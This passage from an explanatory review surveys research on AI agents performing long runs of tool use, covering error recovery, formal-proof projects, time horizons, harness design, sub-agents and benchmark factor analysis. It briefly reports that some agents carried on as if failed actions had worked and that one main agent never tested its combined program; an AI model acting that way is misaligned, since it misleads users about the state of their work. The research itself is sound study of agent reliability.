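This unreliability appears even on short runs, since the tasks needed an average of only 4.4 to 8.8 actions, depending on the business. Tasks that needed more actions didn't necessarily fail more often. Among models that the researchers had not trained on similar tasks, the average success rate was lowest for car insurance, at 33%, although those tasks needed only 4.7 actions on average. Travel tasks needed 8.8 and had a success rate of 40%. The models accessed through company servers ran at medium thinking where that setting was available, so higher settings might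 improve their scores.

Li, Ko and colleagues sorted the failed attempts by their most visible symptom. In 80% of them on average, and in 96% for Opus 5, the agent had failed to recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful search. Some agents carried on as if the action had worked. This is compatible with Toolathlon's finding that the frequency of errors didn't track overall success, because the difficulty here lay in what the agent did after an error.

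### Two long runs that succeeded

Much longer projects have succeeded completely. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem states that no three positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), from the AI company Axiom Math, reports a still larger project, in which dozens of agents directed by the company's staff produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. This theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long, and the agents' work exposed errors in it, most of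 them minor.

These results show that some model-based agents can sustain long projects, such as formalizing a 15,000-page proof. But other agents from the same generation of technology fail four in ten everyday requests, and this difference needs an explanation.

An obvious candidate is exact checking. A proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from the definitions and from results it has already accepted. It rejects a mistake immediately, so the mistake can't pass unnoticed into later work the way the wrong folder did in the website task or the old payment did in the financial review. In the earlier formula, checking raises the share of mistakes that an agent repairs. An agent that repairs 99% of its mistakes can go about a hundred times as far as one that repairs none.

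Exact checking also makes it safe to try again. In Thinkingbox, Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, succeeded in 52% of its attempts. It solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time. When agents are proving a lemma, a small result within a larger proof, the 89% is the figure that matters. One success in 20 attempts is enough, because the checker identifies it and the agents can discard the rest. For a refund or a booking, the company has no such checker, and the first attempt may already have changed a customer's records.

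Other work suggests that checking helps but isn't enough. In the programming chains described earlier, telling agents that their work had failed improved results only modestly. SkillHorizon's software also checks each operation against business rules and returns an explanation when it rejects one. Agents still became less likely to recover as the tasks grew, and many stopped early. These checks are weaker than a proof checker's because an operation can be valid without serving the overall goal, but no checker can make an agent continue once it has stopped.

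The proof projects had other advantages:

- Mathematicians had already proved both theorems, so the agents had detailed arguments to follow.
- A proof divides into lemmas. Once the checker has accepted one, other agents can use it without knowing how its author arrived at it.
- The goal didn't change during the work, and no customer sent new information.
- Nothing the agents did had effects outside the project. They could delete a bad proof and start again.
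- People directed the agents and could step in if the work stalled.

The comparison is also uneven because a benchmark score is an average over many tasks, while the two companies announced projects that had worked. It's unknown how many attempts at similar projects failed.

Proof checkers can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but they can't tell whether the statement and its definitions mean what mathematicians intended. If an agent defined "simple group" wrongly, it could produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem. People have to check the statement and definitions, although these are far shorter than the proof.

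Exact checking therefore probably explains much of the difference, especially when the work divides into small pieces and allows unlimited retries. A direct test would give similar agents the same project with and without the checker, and with and without a human proof to follow. The programming experiment comes closest to this test, and its modest gain from feedback suggests that the proofs did not succeed because of the checker alone.

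### What METR's time horizons measure

METR measures progress on long tasks by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. Task length means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model runs or how many calls it makes. The horizon length in the earlier formula is different because it counts steps.

The doubling time of about seven months that METR reported in 2025 now looks too long, at least for Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR used the company's internal data to estimate that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

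The time a person would need for a task is only a loose guide to the number of calls a model makes. On the same OSWorld 2.0 tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 150 calls, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 when it made them one at a time. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 482 calls in only 103 turns when it could send several at once. Human time also doesn't show how much the calls depend on one another. Looking up 200 temperatures might take a person an hour even though the lookups are independent, while the invoice task, whose steps are more dependent, would take only a few minutes of actual work.

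A time horizon also applies only to the kind of task used to measure it. METR's best-known estimates come mainly from software tasks, on many of which an agent can check its work by running the program. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed less than a quarter of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. Their 50% horizon for that kind of work would therefore be shorter than 45 minutes, even if their horizon for software tasks is longer.

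## How much of the ability lies in the software around the model?

A model on a long run can use only the information and tools that its harness, the software around it, provides. If an agent fails to follow a requirement at step 300, the harness may have deleted it from the context at step 200. A failure that looks like a missing ability in the model may therefore come from poor software, and a better harness could fix it.

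Some failures fit this explanation well. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming task on which the model Kimi K3 worked out a design and then sent the same malformed edit four times. Its harness, OpenHands, stops a run after repeated identical failures, so the run ended with no code written. The same design passed in two other harnesses.

Better harnesses also help on long projects, though the strongest model's gain on HandsOffBench was only seven points.

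### Splitting tasks, summarizing and keeping notes

To split a task, the harness prompts the model for an ordered list of subtasks, runs each in its own short loop, and passes on only the results. In the invoice task, one loop might find the discrepancy and another settle it with Marlow. The model no longer has to work from the whole history at every step, but it still has to divide the task sensibly and include everything that later subtasks need in each result. If the first loop's result includes the invoice error but not the order total, the second loop has to look up the total again.

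When the context window fills up, the harness can replace the older steps with a model-written summary, usually keeping the original request and the latest steps in full. This lets a run continue past the window's limit, but the model writes the summary before it is clear which details later steps will need. Summarizing and similar techniques help most when the window is small. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which a set of these techniques nearly doubled a small model's score with a window of 20,000 tokens.

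An agent can also keep notes in files, which survive when the harness clears the context. *EdgeBench* (2026) compares running 12-hour tasks in one continuous session with restarting the agent up to 100 times in the same workspace. Each restart gives the agent an empty context and a progress file to read and update. Restarting often gave better results, but not for every task and model. The harness also added a judge's feedback to the progress file, so the agent's own notes may not explain all of the improvement.

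With notes, the model doesn't have to remember everything, but it still has to keep the notes accurate and act on them. In the financial review described earlier, the agent recorded the corrected payment in a note but kept using the old payment in its calculations.

### What happens when nobody keeps a record

An agent whose context has just been cleared is in a similar position to a new agent taking over the task. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much such a takeover hinders the work. They had an agent start 75 software repairs and interrupted it at up to three points in each: after its first edit to the code, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. This produced 181 interrupted tasks. A second agent then continued from the same files with one of four kinds of record of the earlier work.

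The table shows the results when the small open model Qwen3.6-27B did both halves of the work. An event is an action by the agent or a result it received.

| Record of the earlier work | Tasks solved | Median events after the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the files | 46.4% | 99 |
| Full log | 52.5% | 41 |
| Free-form summary | 51.4% | 53 |
| Notes with fixed headings | 50.8% | 55 |

Without a record, the second agent had to inspect the files and repeat tests to work out what the first had done. Across the three models that took over, a record reduced the median number of events by 20% to 59% and the tokens processed by 42% to 63%. The opening prompt was about nine times as long with the full log as with the notes, but agents given the full log still processed fewer tokens overall than agents given no record.

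The share of tasks solved rose less, by 6 to 15 percentage points with the full log and by 1 to 11 points with a summary or notes. For two of the three models, the gains from summaries and notes could be due to chance. Losing the record therefore mainly made agents do extra work, which makes sense for software repairs because repeating a test is safe, unlike placing an order twice.

The record was especially useful after a failed test, because the files show the latest edit but not which test failed or why the agent made the edit. Having a record raised one model's success rate on these tasks by up to 19 percentage points.

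However, missing information doesn't explain most of the failures. The first agent had already solved 61 of the 181 tasks before the interruption, so the second agent only had to avoid breaking those solutions. On 110 tasks that still needed work, the second agents solved 14% to 24% without a record and only 24% to 28% with the most helpful record. These are small models, and stronger ones might make better use of the same record.

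### Several devices together

Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OneDayAgent*, built a harness that combines most of these devices with a check of the finished work. They tested it on 104 everyday tasks, such as researching a topic and preparing a slide deck. The harness works as follows:

1. The model splits the request into at most six subtasks.
2. Each subtask runs in its own loop and passes on only its answer and files.
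3. If the context reaches 90% of its budget, the harness condenses the older steps.
4. The model combines the results, and a separate call to the model compares the product with the original request.
5. If this check finds a defect, the model repairs that part and the harness checks the product again.

In one run, the agent had to revise a slide deck about the meanings of flowers. The subtask for editing the slides failed with a file error. The final check showed that the deck was missing, and the repair step produced it.

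A missing file is easy to spot, however. Models that reviewed finished code in the programming chains described earlier were barely better than chance.

Zheng and colleagues switched splitting and the final check on and off, using the model GLM-5.2 throughout:

| Devices switched on | Average score (out of 1) | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 27.6 |
| Splitting only | 0.804 | 38.1 |
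| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 |

These gains are modest, and some of them may be due to chance. With only the final check on, about four of the 104 tasks went to repair. Even if every repair had raised a score from zero to perfect, the average would have risen by only 3.8 points, so repairs probably didn't produce the whole 3.3-point gain.

Zheng and colleagues kept the memory devices, including summarizing, on in all four versions because runs without them overflowed the context or lost information and couldn't finish. This is strong evidence that software can supply some of what a long run requires, but it doesn't show that better memory devices would keep raising the score.

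The harness's effect is also hard to separate from the model's when the same model plans, summarizes, does the work and checks it. Five models in this harness scored between 0.613 and 0.821. Qwen3.6-27B scored lowest, although 57% of its tasks went to repair.

Yan, Su and colleagues (2026) report larger gains in *Harness-of-Harness*, where the same model acts in turn as planner, developer and tester, and each round passes the software and the test findings to the next. After three rounds, three combinations of model and harness scored on average 52% higher, in relative terms, than they did alone. On one programming benchmark, GPT-5.5 in Codex improved from 22% to 73% over ten rounds. Some of this gain may come from the extra work done in more rounds.

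### Handing work to sub-agents

A main agent can also give parts of a task to sub-agents. It writes an assignment, the harness starts another copy of the model with its own context, and the sub-agent returns a report. Each agent has less to keep track of, and several can work at once. But the main agent has to divide the work, decide how long to wait, and make the parts fit together.

In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents on 354 tasks, once with sub-agents available and once without. The table shows the share solved among 100 short software repairs and among the 28 longest development tasks.

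| Agent | Short repairs, alone | Short repairs, with sub-agents | Longest tasks, alone | Longest tasks, with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 71% | 71% | 21% | 25% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 83% | 59% | 7% | 21% |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 77% | 59% | 25% | 25% |

Sub-agents did the most harm on short repairs, where there was little work to divide. Claude Code solved only four more of the longest tasks with sub-agents, but all three agents also passed a larger share of the individual tests on those tasks.

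Overall, the agents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens with sub-agents. They also took longer on average, despite working in parallel. Li, Li and colleagues found coordination failures in 650 of the 1,062 runs with sub-agents available. A third of the failures involved shared files or other resources, for example when one agent overwrote another's work.

In one run, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a program for processing biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes, the main agent divided 22 commands among 20 sub-agents and waited for all of them to finish. It had assumed they could work for two hours. Only two had reported back when time ran out, and the main agent never tested the combined program, which passed 92 of 440 tests. A sub-agent is in effect a very slow tool call, so its results can also arrive late. A future could have served as a placeholder for each missing report,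 but the main agent would still have had to decide when to stop waiting.

Sub-agents worked well when their assignments were clearly separate. In another project, eight of them handled supporting files and checks while Kimi Code's main agent wrote the core of the program. The work took 468 seconds, compared with 734 when the main agent worked alone.

Adding to a harness can make an agent worse at tasks it could already do. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* gradually gave agents more tools, written skills and specialist sub-agents without changing the model. Performance on earlier tasks fell by up to 34.7%, with the largest drop after sub-agents were added.

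### The same model in different harnesses

If the harness matters, changing it should change a model's score. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgencyBench*, tested this on long projects. The benchmark has 32 scenarios of up to five successive tasks, such as building a board game and then adding features. A scenario takes an average of 90 tool calls and a million tokens. On ten of the scenarios, the researchers ran six models in three harnesses:

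| Model | AgencyBench's harness | Anthropic's harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

Claude and GPT each did best in their maker's harness, which Li, Shi and colleagues call a home-field advantage. Claude scored 20.5 points higher in Anthropic's harness than in AgencyBench's, but GPT scored only 1.3 points higher in OpenAI's, which is very little on ten scenarios. Two models from other companies also did best in Anthropic's harness, so part of Claude's gain may come from the quality of that harness.

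Newer models don't consistently have this advantage. Li, Zhou and colleagues compared five models in several harnesses on three benchmarks. Claude Opus 5 did best in Anthropic's Claude Code on two of them, while GPT-6 Astra never did best in OpenAI's Codex. On 63 difficult command-line tasks, which of the two models did better depended on the harness. Claude solved 57% and GPT 49% in OpenHands, but in a minimal harness called Pi, Claude solved 30% and GPT 60%. Pi sets no time limit on commands by default, and 34 runs across two benchmarks hung on a final command that never finished. GPT usually set its own limits, which probably helped it in Pi.

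Some differences between harnesses are due to chance. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated runs without changing anything. On 45 hard software repairs, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same model in the same harness. A few differences were larger, but which harness did better depended on the model. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses with one model on a larger set of repairs, but 14 points above one of them with another model on the hard set.

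*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that three models ranked in the same order on 36 longer AI research tasks in all three harness settings. Each model's best result in three attempts barely changed between settings, while its average changed somewhat more. The harness therefore mainly affected how consistently a model did well.

Harnesses may also matter less as models improve. In scores collected by *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), GPT-4o solved 23.2% to 38.8% of a set of software repairs, depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 solved 73.2% to 77.6%. But *Harness-Bench* (2026), which compares ten models in seven harnesses, found this pattern only on a lenient measure. When measured by the share of tasks that earned full credit, stronger models varied about as much across harnesses as weaker ones.

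### Dividing the credit

*MedicalHarness* (2026) shows how to divide the credit by running every model in every harness several times. A score is then the sum of several parts:

$$y_{mh} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is the effect of the model and $\beta_h$ is the effect of the harness. The term $\gamma_{mh}$ is the effect of the particular pair, and $\varepsilon$ is the variation between reruns.

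In ShellBench, Koc and colleagues ran 11 models in all five of their harnesses. Applied to their 55 published average scores, this method attributes about 96% of the variation to the model, less than 1% to the harness, and about 4% to the specific pairing of the two and chance combined. But the 11 models range from weak to strong. Among the four strongest, the model accounts for only about 15% of the variation and the harness for 47%, with the rest due to pairing and chance. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% in Pi and 55.4% in Claude Code. The choice of harness can therefore matter more than the choice among leading models, though no harness turns a weak model into a strong one.

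These percentages compare existing harnesses, all of which run the loop and return results to the model. They don't measure how much a model depends on the features the harnesses share, and OneDayAgent's runs without memory suggest that it depends completely on some of those features.

To find out whether poor software explains failures on long runs in particular, researchers would need to run the same models and harnesses on the same kind of work at several lengths, with equal budgets and repeated attempts. If a harness helped mainly on long runs, rather than equally at every length, that would show that part of the difficulty of long runs lay in the software. Recording whether each run ended normally, as *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does, would also be useful, because a crash and a wrong answer need different fixes.

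The study of sub-agents comes closest to this comparison. On average, using sub-agents lowered the share of tests passed by 8.3 percentage points on the benchmark with the smallest programs and raised it by 4.3 points on the one with the largest. We would expect this if software could supply part of what long runs require, but the benchmarks also differ in the kind of work, and each agent attempted each task only once in each mode.

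## Do scores on short tests predict success on long runs?

If the same models do best on single tool calls and on long runs, a separate ability for long tool use is hard to detect from the scores. Researchers usually study this question with factor analysis, which psychologists developed for human intelligence tests.

### Factor analysis with five invented models

Suppose five models take a mathematics test and a test of single tool calls. The last two columns show two possible sets of results on long runs.

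| Model | Mathematics | Single calls | Long runs (same order) | Long runs (shuffled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95% | 25% | 20% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 20% | 5% |
| C | 70% | 85% | 15% | 15% |
| D | 60% | 80% | 10% | 25% |
| E | 50% | 75% | 5% | 10% |

If the long runs rank the models in the same order as the other two tests, one number for each model, its general ability, is enough to reproduce all three of its scores. The correlation between any two tests is then 1, meaning that their scores rise together perfectly. The shuffled column contains the same five scores, but its correlation with the other tests is zero. General ability then accounts for only two of the three tests, or two thirds of the variance (the amount by which the models' scores differ).

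Real scores fall somewhere in between. Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for the correlations among tests. With one factor, the score of model $i$ on test $j$ is

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the score after rescaling, so that every test has the same average and spread, and $g_i$ is the model's general ability. The loading $\lambda_j$ measures how closely scores on test $j$ follow that ability, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else, including special skills and luck. General ability explains a share $\lambda_j^2$ of the variance on test $j$ and produces a correlation of $\lambda_j \lambda_k$ between tests $j$ and $k$.

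The rescaling removes all information about how hard a test is. In the "same order" column, for example, the correlation is perfect even though Model A completes only a quarter of the long runs. In addition, a separate ability shows up as a factor only if several tests depend on it. This table has just one test of long runs, so the analysis can't tell a separate ability from chance.

### One factor behind ten tests

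*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten well-known tests. A single factor explained 75% of the variance. Two of the tests, Terminal-Bench and τ²-Bench (the successor to the customer service test τ-bench), require many steps. The table compares these two with four of the others.

| Test | Kind of task | Loading | Variance explained |
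|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 0.943 | 89% |
| LiveCodeBench | Short programming problems | 0.926 | 86% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 0.834 | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions on many subjects | 0.825 | 68% |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service with tools | 0.818 | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | 0.768 | 59% |

The two multi-step tests follow the general factor about as closely as MMLU-Pro does and more closely than Humanity's Last Exam does, even though those two consist of single questions, so the loadings show no sign of a separate ability. But the general factor leaves about a third of the variance on each multi-step test unexplained, and two tests are very few for detecting a second factor. If the two tests shared an ability of their own, their scores would correlate more strongly than the 0.68 that the general factor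 alone produces ($0.834 \times 0.818$), but the loadings don't show whether they do.

Mixing old and new models also makes a single factor more likely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models. Epoch AI warns that comparing old models with new ones raises such correlations. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

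Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in benchmark scores largely reflects model size. Larger models tend to do better at everything, so even unrelated abilities will appear related. Kearns built a statistical model that treats size separately from the abilities it affects. It fitted the scores better than ordinary factor analysis, and the dominant factor disappeared. The scores came from short reasoning tasks, so they don't show whether long tool use would then appear as a separate ability.

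### Predicting agent scores from a hundred questions

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether a model's answers to short questions can predict its scores on four agent benchmarks, using 14 strong models released within about a year of one another. The benchmarks are GAIA and three programming tests: SWE-bench Verified (repairing bugs), SWE-bench Multimodal (repairing bugs whose reports include images) and SWT-bench (writing tests that expose bugs).

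The method works as follows:

1. Set one of the 14 models aside.
2. Search 19 short tests for 100 questions on which the other 13 models' results best track their agent scores. Part of the selection also favors questions that capture broad differences between models.
3. Fit a formula that turns the answers to those questions into a predicted agent score.
4. Apply the formula to the model that was set aside, then repeat the procedure for each of the others.

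Among tens of thousands of questions, some will match the order of 13 models by luck. Setting aside a fourteenth model helps identify these questions, because the match should fail when that model is added.

| Agent benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
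| SWT-bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

These are good predictions for so little testing. Just 25 questions gave an average rank correlation of 0.83, as one would expect if the questions mainly measured one general ability.

Small errors are easy to achieve on some of these benchmarks because strong models have similar scores. Lasso, a standard regression method that Song and colleagues used for comparison, had an average error of only 2.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, even though it could hardly rank the models (its rank correlation was 0.15). The rank correlations are therefore more informative, but with 14 models they are uncertain. A rough 95% confidence interval for the 0.67 on SWE-bench Verified runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. Without a statistical correction for noise in the agent scores, that correlation fell to 0.39.

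The range of tasks is also narrow. Three of the four benchmarks are about programming, and none of the four is designed to test how agents handle delayed results. All the agents ran in the same harness. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't predict an ability that none of the 19 short tests measures. Waiting correctly for a supplier's reply may well be such an ability.

### Which questions did the predicting?

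If a long run were only a series of single calls, function-calling questions should be among the best predictors of success. The only such questions in the pool came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. They made up 11 of the 100 questions chosen to predict GAIA scores, 12 of those for SWE-bench Verified, 7 for SWE-bench Multimodal and none for SWT-bench. Overall, they were 7.5% of the chosen questions, slightly less than their roughly 9% share of the pool drawn from 19 tests.

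The method relied much more on three other tests. PlanBench, a set of planning problems, supplied 122 of the 400 questions. VisualWebBench, which tests understanding of web pages from images, supplied 84, and VisualPuzzles, a set of picture puzzles, supplied 54. PlanBench's large share makes sense, since agents have to plan. But 63 of the 100 questions for SWE-bench Verified, which involves no pictures, came from the two visual tests.

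The picture puzzles probably happen to separate the strongest models from the rest, since solving them is unlikely to help a model repair code. Song and colleagues make a similar point about code-writing questions, which contributed little because most of the 14 models could already answer them. A question that every model gets right can't predict differences between them, even if it tests an essential skill.

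The same may be true of function calls. An agent has to be able to write them to start a task, but once all the leading models can, other differences determine which ones finish. This would fit two earlier results. Toolathlon found that the frequency of failed calls didn't track overall success, and AsyncTool found that Kimi K2 chose functions as well as GPT-4.1 but completed far fewer problems. Another possible reason is noise in the Berkeley scores, since the benchmark's scorer can reject sensible arguments for being worded differently.

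### When short tests fail to predict

In *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025), however, scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming mostly correlated negatively with scores on SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and τ²-Bench. Six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

This result conflicts less with Song and colleagues' than it seems to. The general scores came from base models, which have been pre-trained but not tuned, while the agent scores came from the tuned versions. Any tool-use training that a developer added in between would change only the agent scores. The general scores also varied too little to predict much from, with a range of only two points on MMLU. Finally, Qin and colleagues had at most 12 models for each comparison, and with 12, a correlation between about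 −0.58 and 0.58 could easily be due to chance.

Models that score almost the same on a short test can differ widely on a longer one, as happened in a game that Haznitrama and colleagues gave to ten models. A token is hidden in one of several boxes, and the model opens one box at a time. Each time the model finds the token, the token moves to a box that hasn't held it before. The model sees a record of all its moves and loses points for opening a box that it could have known was empty. In a text version with eight boxes, games took about 18 to 27 guesses on average. Nine of the ten models scored a perfect 1, and the other scored 0.95. With 12 boxes and two kinds of token, games took about 53 to 129 guesses, and scores ranged from 0.54 to 1. No one could have predicted those differences from the nearly identical scores on the easier version. The second version was more complicated as well as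 longer, though, so length may not be the whole cause.

Qin and colleagues also found short questions that predicted agent scores much better. They made these questions from individual steps in records of successful work. In one kind, a model reads the first part of a software repair and chooses the best next plan, such as rerunning a script to see whether the bug is gone. In another, the model writes the next command. Base models' scores on these questions had a strong positive correlation with the tuned versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified.

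This is some evidence that researchers can test a long run one decision at a time, provided that each test includes the history leading up to the decision. Ordinary function-calling questions leave that history out. The evidence is limited because the comparison excludes several models whose base versions weren't public. The correlation also became stronger when the researchers removed the questions with the longest histories. This could mean that handling a long history matters little, or it could be the result of a technical fault, since GLM-4.5 scored exactly zero on one of the removed question types while a smaller model from the same family scored 27%.

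*Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) more directly compares 15 models' scores on general capability tests with how well they carried out particular operations during τ²-Bench tasks. The general scores only partly predicted this performance. Models with similar general scores could differ substantially on the operations, and the differences persisted across separate subsets of the tasks, so they weren't just chance. Knowing how well a model performed the operations also made its task score much easier to predict, which is less surprising because both describe its behavior on the same benchmark.

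*From Atomic to Agentic* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored similarly on solving whole problems but differed significantly on the abilities a model needs to do mathematics as an agent.

### "Claudiness"

If agent tasks drew on a shared ability of their own, models should differ along a second dimension once general ability is removed. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for one using principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. The first component gave positive weight to all the main tests and explained about half the variance. The second was much smaller. These tests had the largest weights on it:

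| Test | Kind of task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Understanding images | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |

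All four positive weights belong to agent tests. A model scores high on this component if it does better on these tests, relative to vision and hard mathematics, than expected from its general ability. The component got its nickname because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

This is the closest that a broad analysis of scores has come to finding a separate ability for agent tasks. But the component was only borderline significant, so it could be noise. Most models lacked scores on some tests, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models, which may exaggerate patterns shared by one company's models. The component also combines being good at agent tasks with being bad at vision and mathematics. Long tool use doesn't require a model to be bad at understanding videos, so the component probably reflects Anthropic's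 priorities as well as any ability that agent tasks share.

An update, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), found that Claude models still did better on software engineering than their general scores would suggest. The weakness in mathematics may be fading, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores. The update compares only programming with mathematics, so it doesn't show whether the advantage on other agent tasks has lasted.

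### Why correlation can't settle the question

Even a perfect correlation between scores on short tests and success on long runs would have two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" and the "contingent" world. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs all the tests, so improving it raises every score. In the contingent world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one separately. Similarly, expensive hotels tend to have both better restaurants and better swimming pools because they can pay for both, even though hiring a new chef doesn't improve the pool. The scores look much the same in both worlds.

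Epoch AI sees the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on programming agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The warning in Song and colleagues' paper about misuse of their method also supports this view. A developer who knew the 100 questions could train a model to answer them, which would raise its predicted agent score without making it a better agent.

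A general factor doesn't rule out separate abilities either. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) describes the leading theory of human cognitive abilities, which places a general factor above reasoning, memory and several other abilities. Psychologists treat these as different abilities even though people who are good at one tend to be good at the rest.

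Correlation also doesn't measure how often models succeed. In SkillHorizon's simulated businesses, the order of five models on the smallest tasks had a rank correlation of 0.7 with their order on the largest, about the same as Epoch AI's median for pairs of benchmarks. Grok 4.6 came first on both, but the models' average completion rate fell from 76% to 22%. Someone choosing a model could have used the small tasks to pick the best of the five, but not to tell whether it would usually complete the largest ones. The order was also misleading in one important case, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did slightly worse than Gemini 3.8 Flash on the smallest tasks but completed three times as many of the largest.

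Song and colleagues do predict the level of success, but they need the other models' agent scores to fit their formula. Without those scores, results on the short questions would not show whether the best model would complete 80% of the tasks or 20%.

A better statistical test would give models of about the same age and size several kinds of long run, some with delayed results, and several reliable tests of single calls. Freiesleben recommends working out how an ability should relate to others before building tests for it. If long runs require a separate ability, scores on different long runs should correlate more closely with one another than with scores on single calls, even after removing the effect of general ability. Without that pattern, a separate ability would be hard to defend on statistical grounds. But developers might also have produced the pattern by training some models on long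 runs and others not. To rule that out, researchers would have to train a model on single calls alone and measure whether its long runs improve.

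## Why is this behaviour rare in training data?

Developers say that pre-training text contains very few records of long runs of tool use. A model that had read many such records might need little extra practice to manage a long run itself.

### What developers report

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes multi-step reasoning, long-term planning and tool use as "rare in natural data and costly to scale". Natural data here means text that people wrote for their own purposes, not to train a model. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) calls long runs with tool calls "extremely scarce in real-world corpora". It adds that a model fresh from pre-training is so unfamiliar with them that it explores inefficiently when reinforcement learning begins. *REDSearcher* (2026), a paper on web-search agents, points out that pre-training gives a model no experience of acting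 on its surroundings and seeing how they respond.

IQuest Research reports in *IQuest-Q1* (2026) that suitable trajectories are scarce and concentrated in a few kinds of task and environment. A lack of variety can cause errors. On one long task, the company's model made 35 calls with the wrong tool names or parameters. An agent built on the same model traced the problem to training data that heavily favored one format for tool calls.

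These statements are mostly assertions. The developers made them while explaining why they had created artificial training data, and gave no count of the trajectories in a collection of web text. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the nearest thing to a count. It applied a classifier to a random sample of about 250,000 passages of web text and found that about 14% describe a procedure with several steps.

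Instructions for multi-step work are therefore common. But they explain how to do a task, such as claiming hospital expenses, without recording anyone doing it, and the researchers acknowledge that such passages contain no explicit trajectories. The passages supply goals, descriptions of tools and the order of the steps, but not what the tools returned, so the researchers had a language model make up those results to create trajectories. In a long run, the missing results matter most because each decision depends on earlier ones.

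### A bug fix as published and as done

Suppose an online shop sometimes shows customers the wrong delivery date. After two days of work, a developer fixes the fault by changing one line of code, and anyone can read the change in the shop's public repository.

| What the developer did | What happened | What the public record keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Placed a test order at 3 p.m. | The date was correct | Nothing |
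| Updated the calendar software, suspecting a fault in it | Two other features broke | Nothing, because the developer undid the update |
| Emailed a customer to ask when she had ordered | She replied the next morning: at 11:40 p.m. | Nothing |
| Set the clock to 11:40 p.m. and ordered again | The date was wrong | A new test that uses this time |
| Corrected the time zone in one line | All tests passed after 40 minutes | The new line and a short message |

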